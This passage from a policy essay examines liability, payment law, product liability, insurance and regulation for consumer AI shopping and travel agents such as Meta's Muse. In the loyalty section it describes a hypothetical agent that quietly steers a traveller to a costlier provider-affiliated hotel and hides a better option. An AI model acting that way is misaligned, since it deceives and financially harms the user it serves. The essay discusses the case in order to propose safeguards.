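The coat's buyer approved the purchase. If Muse had bought it without asking, she might expect the law on unauthorised payments to protect her, but legislators wrote that law with thieves in mind. Unlike a thief, an agent usually has some permission, and the dispute is about whether it covered the purchase.

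American law allows software to make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The federal E-Sign Act also recognises contracts made by software, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

The uniform act also lets a person undo some mistakes, but only those she makes herself while dealing with someone else's program. If she types 11 coats instead of one and the shop's website gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel by telling the shop promptly and returning the coats unused. The rule does not obviously help when her own agent makes the mistake.

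The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer starts without actual authority and from which the customer gets no benefit. But if she gave that person her card or login, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised until she has told her bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

This fits agents badly, because software isn't a person. The customer could lose either way. A court could decide that she made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool, or that the agent's provider made it, in which case the exception might apply because she had given the provider access to her account. A customer who stops trusting an agent should tell her bank as well as disconnecting it.

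Credit cards fall under slightly different rules in the Truth in Lending Act, which limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. But a use counts as authorised if the person had "apparent" authority, meaning that the cardholder gave others good reason to believe the person was allowed to use the card. Connecting a card to an agent may be enough to create that authority. Store credit, which paid for Annica Benning's unwanted bikini, probably falls outside both acts.

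Under British and European payment rules, whether a payment is authorised depends on whether the payer consented. Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* (2026) lists an agent's authority and the authorisation of its transactions among the legal questions that firms must answer under rules written before AI agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that British regulators might first ask whether the user authorised the agent to act at all, and then whether each payment stayed within her limits, such as a £100 budget. If a payment exceeded them, the company that supplied the agent might have to take some responsibility.

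A small trial in Britain shows how a bank could apply the second part. Media Drum World describes an agent that bought nine mini margherita pizzas under an agreement with Lloyds Bank, which set a maximum for each payment and each month. The agent never received the account's security details. The bank can easily refuse a payment above the limit, but the limits don't help it detect an order for the wrong pizza. A customer with that complaint would need to rely on ordinary consumer law, which the payment firm TrueLayer reportedly said would apply.

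It is less clear which protections cover a purchase through Muse. Under Section 75 of Britain's Consumer Credit Act, a card company shares the seller's liability for purchases between £100 and £30,000. According to Media Drum World, the consumer group Which? has said nobody yet knows whether Section 75 or the card networks' chargeback system applies to purchases through an AI platform. Guidance that regulators issued in March makes a business responsible for its own AI agent, even if another company built it, so an airline would be responsible if its assistant gave a passenger false information. The guidance does not settle who pays when the passenger's own agent misreads her instructions.

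### What Europe's new product law will cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products released after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI that runs in the cloud, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

She still couldn't recover her money for the coat under the directive. It covers death, injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. A purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough for a claim. A family might have a claim if an agent deleted their photographs, or cancelled a prescription and put someone in hospital, but they would have to rely on another law if it paid the wrong landlord.

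For harms it does cover, the directive fixes several of the problems Reed and colleagues describe. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a model developer could be liable even if it never dealt with the user. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its link to the harm, provided the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

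The directive matters particularly for shared failures because it removes the option to cap a producer's total liability. The 1985 version let countries set a cap for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as it was at least €70 million. Without a cap, a producer could be liable to everyone injured by one bad update.

OpenAI began opening Dots to European subscribers on December 2, a week before the new rules apply. The old directive still governs products released before the change, but a substantial modification counts as a new release, even if it comes through an update. In the first cases, lawyers may therefore argue about which version of an agent caused the harm.

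### Should an agent owe its user loyalty?

An agent can also cost its user money while working exactly as its provider intends. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, describes an AI travel agent that books an expensive hotel affiliated with its provider without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews. The traveller gets a pleasant room and, not knowing about the cheaper hotel, has no reason to complain.

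PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* reports that Meta expects most Muse users to stay on the free tier, so it will have to cover the costs with a $100 plan and commissions from shops. The commissions give Meta a reason to let Muse favour shops that pay more, though they don't show that it does.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies that develop or supply agents to owe users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers owe their clients. Lawyers are fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to put someone else's interests before their own. The duty would bind the companies, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. It would have four parts:

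1. The company must disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent.
2. It must not steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm them.
3. It may use data from a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses.
4. It must get clear consent before certain high-stakes actions.

They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because a user can't judge options the agent never showed her. They would begin with fields such as finance and healthcare, where professionals already owe similar duties, and limit the duty to what the user has delegated.

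Courts are unlikely to create this duty on their own, so new legislation or regulation would have to impose it. Agency law sets out the duties of someone who acts for another person, but Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as the user's instrument. The company behind the software probably isn't the user's agent either, because the user doesn't directly control what the company does.

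Proving a breach would also be difficult. A human adviser who hides a cheaper hotel usually knows why, but a model's choice may result from its training, its provider's instructions or the hotel's position on the page. Position strongly affected the shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested. One booking could not separate these causes, but a regulator could run the same 1,000 requests with and without a commission. If one hotel's share rose from 30% to 45% with the commission, that would be good evidence of steering.

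Loyalty to many users at once is a harder problem. A lawyer normally can't represent two clients with opposing interests in the same case. If 300 stranded passengers use the same provider and one flight has 40 seats, the provider can't get the best result for all of them. It could allocate the seats by a fair rule, such as first come, first served, but the traditional duty to one client gives little guidance on how to do that.

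A duty of loyalty would address conflicts of interest better than ordinary mistakes, since a loyal agent can still misread the date of an overnight flight. The duty of care that professionals also owe fits such errors better, but a court would have to decide how often a careful agent may be wrong.

### Why sensible choices can leave everyone exposed

Even if each provider paid for all the harm to its own users, the shared risk could remain too high. *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) models a similar problem in banking. Each bank divides its money among several risky assets and fails if its losses are too large. A single bank is usually safest spreading its money across all the assets, but if every bank does this, they all hold the same mixture and fail together.

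They assumed that the cost to society rises faster than the number of failed banks, so ten failures at once cost more than ten failures in different years. Society can then be better off if banks hold different mixtures of assets, even though each bank is more likely to fail. This creates a dilemma for regulators, because rules that make each bank safer can make the whole system more fragile.

Agent providers choose suppliers rather than investments. Suppose ten providers of equal size each need one cloud company. The most reliable company is down one day in 1,000, nine others are each down one day in 800, and their outages are independent.

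| | All ten use the best supplier | Each uses a different supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that a provider is down on a given day | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Chance that all ten are down together | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| Expected harm per day, if harm rises with the square of the number down | 0.1 units | 0.012 units |

The square is an assumption meant to reflect how substitutes run out when many services fail together. Under this assumption, using different suppliers cuts expected harm by almost 90%, although the average provider has slightly more outages.

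No provider has much reason to be the first to leave the best supplier. A provider that switched would have 25% more outages, and most of the benefit would go to other companies' customers, who could use it on days when their own providers were down. It might win some of those customers, but such days come about once every three years, and its extra outages would also drive customers away.

Liability alone doesn't correct this. A provider that chose the most dependable supplier has a strong argument that it took reasonable care. A court looking at one provider would probably agree, and could reach the same conclusion about all ten.

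### Why insurers fear losses that arrive together

Insurance spreads a loss among people who didn't suffer it, so it works badly when everyone has a loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1 million agent users, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $500 in a year. The insurer can expect to pay $500,000 that year, or 50 cents per user.

If the losses are independent, the total varies little from year to year, so the insurer can charge a little more than 50 cents and be confident of paying everyone.

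If a fault affects either every customer or none, the insurer must be able to pay $500 million in the year it occurs. Suppose investors expect an 8% annual return for keeping that sum available. That return alone costs $40 million a year, or $40 per customer, which is 80 times the expected loss. Few people would pay $40 a year to insure against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $500.

The insurer could limit its total payments for any one event. With a limit of $50 million, the cover would become affordable again, but each customer would get only $50 in the year when everyone claims.

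The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by a single AI fault. From January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk offered American insurers standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

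This shows that insurers are worried, but not how many policies now exclude AI. The wording is optional, and some insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold cover for faulty AI tools since 2025. An AIG company is also one of the insurers behind Link. Purchase protection is easier to insure than an agent's conduct in general, because each claim has a limit and the riskiest purchases are excluded. The number of claims isn't limited, though, so a fault that made a million agents buy the wrong product would still be expensive.

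### Who oversees a shared agent service?

British regulators have been the most active so far. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that one retail assistant could raise concerns for four regulators at once, those responsible for consumer law, finance, data protection and online safety. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that in a joint letter on November 16, the four asked companies to engage with them early and to check later product changes as well as the launch version.

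Changes need checking because an update can alter which rules apply. An agent that explains a household's spending may be outside financial regulation, but it could need a licence if it starts recommending loans. Muse cannot yet see users' bank balances in the UK. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that Meta wants to connect it to British banks after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. The Financial Conduct Authority warned that calling a company a technology provider doesn't exempt it from financial rules.

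Some oversight of Muse has depended on Meta's voluntary cooperation. Meta agreed to report to the data protection regulator as Muse develops, but it declined the Financial Conduct Authority's suggestion to test Muse in the authority's trial programme before launch, according to Media Drum World. Meta says it has engaged constructively.

These regulators can protect individual users from unfair terms or misuse of their data, but none of them has the specific job of assessing what would happen if several agent services failed at the same time. Other laws come closer to addressing that risk but have different targets.

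The EU AI Act sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The code of practice for complying with these duties concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model that misreads arrival dates for a million travellers could do a lot of damage without posing any of these dangers. The act also has rules for high-risk systems, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that they depend on a system's intended use, which suits a recruitment tool better than an agent that might take on almost any task.

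Financial regulators have rules for suppliers whose failure could hit many firms. EU authorities have designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). These include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

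Britain has designated nine critical third parties. The first four, in July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and financial firms informed during a major incident. But oversight covers only the services they provide to UK financial firms (FCA, 2026, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). If Muse stopped working for every household in Britain, these rules wouldn't apply unless the same fault affected a designated supplier's services to financial firms.

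In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, published in June 2026, deals with agents directly. It would have agent providers register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would keep a list of those that meet basic privacy and security standards. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to develop ways for a bank or shop to verify an agent and what its user has allowed it to do. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that even registered providers wouldn't have to use the resulting NIST standard.

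They also propose that providers report harmful incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from a user's instructions. Existing proposals for reporting by AI developers mostly concern catastrophic threats, so they would not cover an agent that deletes someone's email. The reports could also help trace shared faults, as in the system Chan and colleagues propose.

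| Rules | Whom they cover | What they miss in a consumer agent service |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Connectors, outages and most everyday errors |
| EU rules for critical suppliers to finance | 19 technology suppliers | Service to households |
| UK rules for critical suppliers to finance | Nine suppliers | Service to households |
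| UK consumer and data protection law | Companies offering agents to UK users | Failures across several providers at once |
| Draft AI AGENT Act | US agent providers | Everything for now, because it isn't law |
| NIST's work on agent standards | Companies that choose to follow the standards | Companies that don't |

Consumer agents are therefore far from unregulated, but the rules about shared failure mostly stop at the model or at the bank.

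### Should governments designate agent services as critical?

A government could close that gap by designating the largest agent services as critical, much as Britain does for suppliers to financial firms. Regulators could then require a provider to list its suppliers, practise recovering from an outage, and show that users can stop their agents when the main service is down. They could also combine several providers' lists to find any connector or cloud region they all depend on. Competitors are unlikely to share those lists with each other voluntarily.

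British politicians have moved some way in this direction. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that, after the July designations, the committee said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as the financial sector uses more AI. The committee was still concerned with that sector rather than with households.

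The main argument for acting early is that dependence is hard to reverse. Once businesses have closed their phone lines and customers have forgotten how to manage without an agent, a provider has less reason to accept costly duties and a government is less able to impose them. Adding a second supplier is also easier at the start than after a service has 100 million users.

The case for waiting is that most people can still do without an agent. Regulators writing rules now would have to guess which layer will matter most, and their rules could lock in today's designs. Financial regulators have favoured testing over new legislation. In its speech *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, the FCA promised "no new rules" on AI and announced live trials that include payments by agents. However, Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) reports that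 the FCA will consider whether those payments need different regulation.

Compliance costs could also protect the largest companies. If meeting the duties cost $20 million a year, a service with 10 million users would pay $2 per user, and one with 200,000 would pay $100. Designating only the biggest services would spare the small ones this cost. But customers might take designation as government approval, even though the Financial Conduct Authority stresses that it is not authorisation. If they moved to designated services for safety, a policy meant to reduce dependence on a few companies would increase it.

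Full designation looks premature while most users have good substitutes. A duty to report makes more sense now, because it would cost much less and provide the evidence needed to decide on designation. Providers above a certain size could report their outages, their main suppliers, the number of users with standing tasks, and any fault that affected many users at once. A government could then set a threshold in advance, such as a million people relying on a service for tasks that can't wait a day, and designate a provider that crosses it. Meta's reporting arrangement with the British data protection regulator is a possible starting point, but it is voluntary and concerns personal data, so it would need to be widened to cover outages and shared faults.
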